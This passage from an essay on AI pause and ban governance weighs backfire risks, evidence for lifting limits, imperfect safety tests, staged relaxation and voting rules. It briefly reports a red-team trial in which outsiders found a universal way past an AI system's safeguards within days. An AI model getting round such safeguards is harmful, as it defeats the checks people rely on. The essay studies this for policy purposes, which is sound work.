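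Bostrom lists more than a dozen ways in which a pause could backfire. A brief moratorium might become a permanent ban, or the apparatus that enforces it might push the world towards totalitarianism. Computing hardware might also keep improving during the pause, so that AI advances dangerously fast when it ends. The first two risks count against permanent institutions and the third against temporary ones. However, Scher and colleagues propose a treaty that also restricts chips and research, which would reduce the hardware surplus at the end of a pause.

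### What evidence would justify stopping?

As the earlier example of two possible worlds showed, a long period without a catastrophe while a ban is in force is weak evidence about the underlying danger. If the judges initially give equal odds to an underlying hazard that has stayed at 1% a year and one that has halved every 20 years, 60 years without a catastrophe under a ban that cuts the hazard by 90% should raise their confidence in the decline from 50% to only 51%.

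Smaller incidents are more frequent and so more informative. If inspectors stopped fifty attempts to build a banned system in the first year and six in the sixtieth, something would have changed, but the inspectors might be deterring people who would try again as soon as the ban ended. Finke similarly objects to using the absence of AI accidents as the test, because safe operation under the limits is weak evidence about what would happen without them, and because anyone who wanted to keep the limits could cause an accident on purpose.

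Direct tests of the technology are more relevant, but they can also mislead. Finke describes a trial in which testers spent about 3,000 hours trying to defeat an AI system's safeguards. None found a method that worked on all ten test cases. When the developer opened the challenge to the public, several people found one within five days. Even taken at face value, 3,000 hours without a success can rule out only success rates above about one per thousand hours, and a popular system runs for far longer than that.

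Bostrom models the value of imperfect tests. In his example, a system with a 30% chance of causing a catastrophe fails each test 30% of the time, and researchers test again whenever they have cut the risk by a fifth. Such tests can identify a very dangerous system but can't reliably distinguish a 10% risk from a 20% one. They are still useful because they let decision-makers launch early after good results and wait after bad ones, which a fixed launch date doesn't allow. The benefit disappears if decision-makers would launch, or refuse to, whatever the results.

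Tests that coarse aren't enough for a ban that must hold the risk to a few per cent over all time, because the judges need to know where the hazard is heading as well as its present level. In the first model, the hazard is 0.125% a year when the 60-year institution ends. If it keeps halving, the total remaining risk is 3.5%. If it stays at that level, there is a 71% chance of catastrophe within the next thousand years. Knowing why the hazard fell, for example because of a defence that works against a whole class of weapons or a method that reveals an AI's goals, would give the judges a basis for a forecast that a record of good results cannot.

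Relaxing the rules in stages supplies some of the missing evidence. Members can raise a cap on computing power slightly, watch what happens, and lower it again after a minor failure. This works for dangers that grow gradually and can be noticed early. It offers little protection if the first failure past some threshold is irreversible, and it works badly if a model released at one stage cannot be recalled at the next.

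Almost everyone qualified to judge has a stake in the answer. Developers gain if the limits end, and the institution's own staff may lose their jobs. Finke considers a council of experts but expects states to resist letting it decide, because they may weigh unemployment against extinction differently or be more cautious than the council. As a compromise, he suggests that the new organisation propose the conditions and its members accept or reject them. An outside reviewer also needs access to the evidence, but METR's reviews of Anthropic, described earlier, depended on what the company chose to share.

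The voting rule determines which mistakes are more likely. Suppose two governments judge independently, and each reaches the wrong conclusion 20% of the time. If both must agree to end the restrictions, they will end them too early in 4% of cases where the danger remains, and fail to lift them in 36% of cases where it has passed. If both must agree to keep the restrictions, the figures are reversed. Requiring agreement to end restrictions suits a technology that nobody could bring back under control, whereas requiring agreement to keep them suits one that people could ban again after a mistake.
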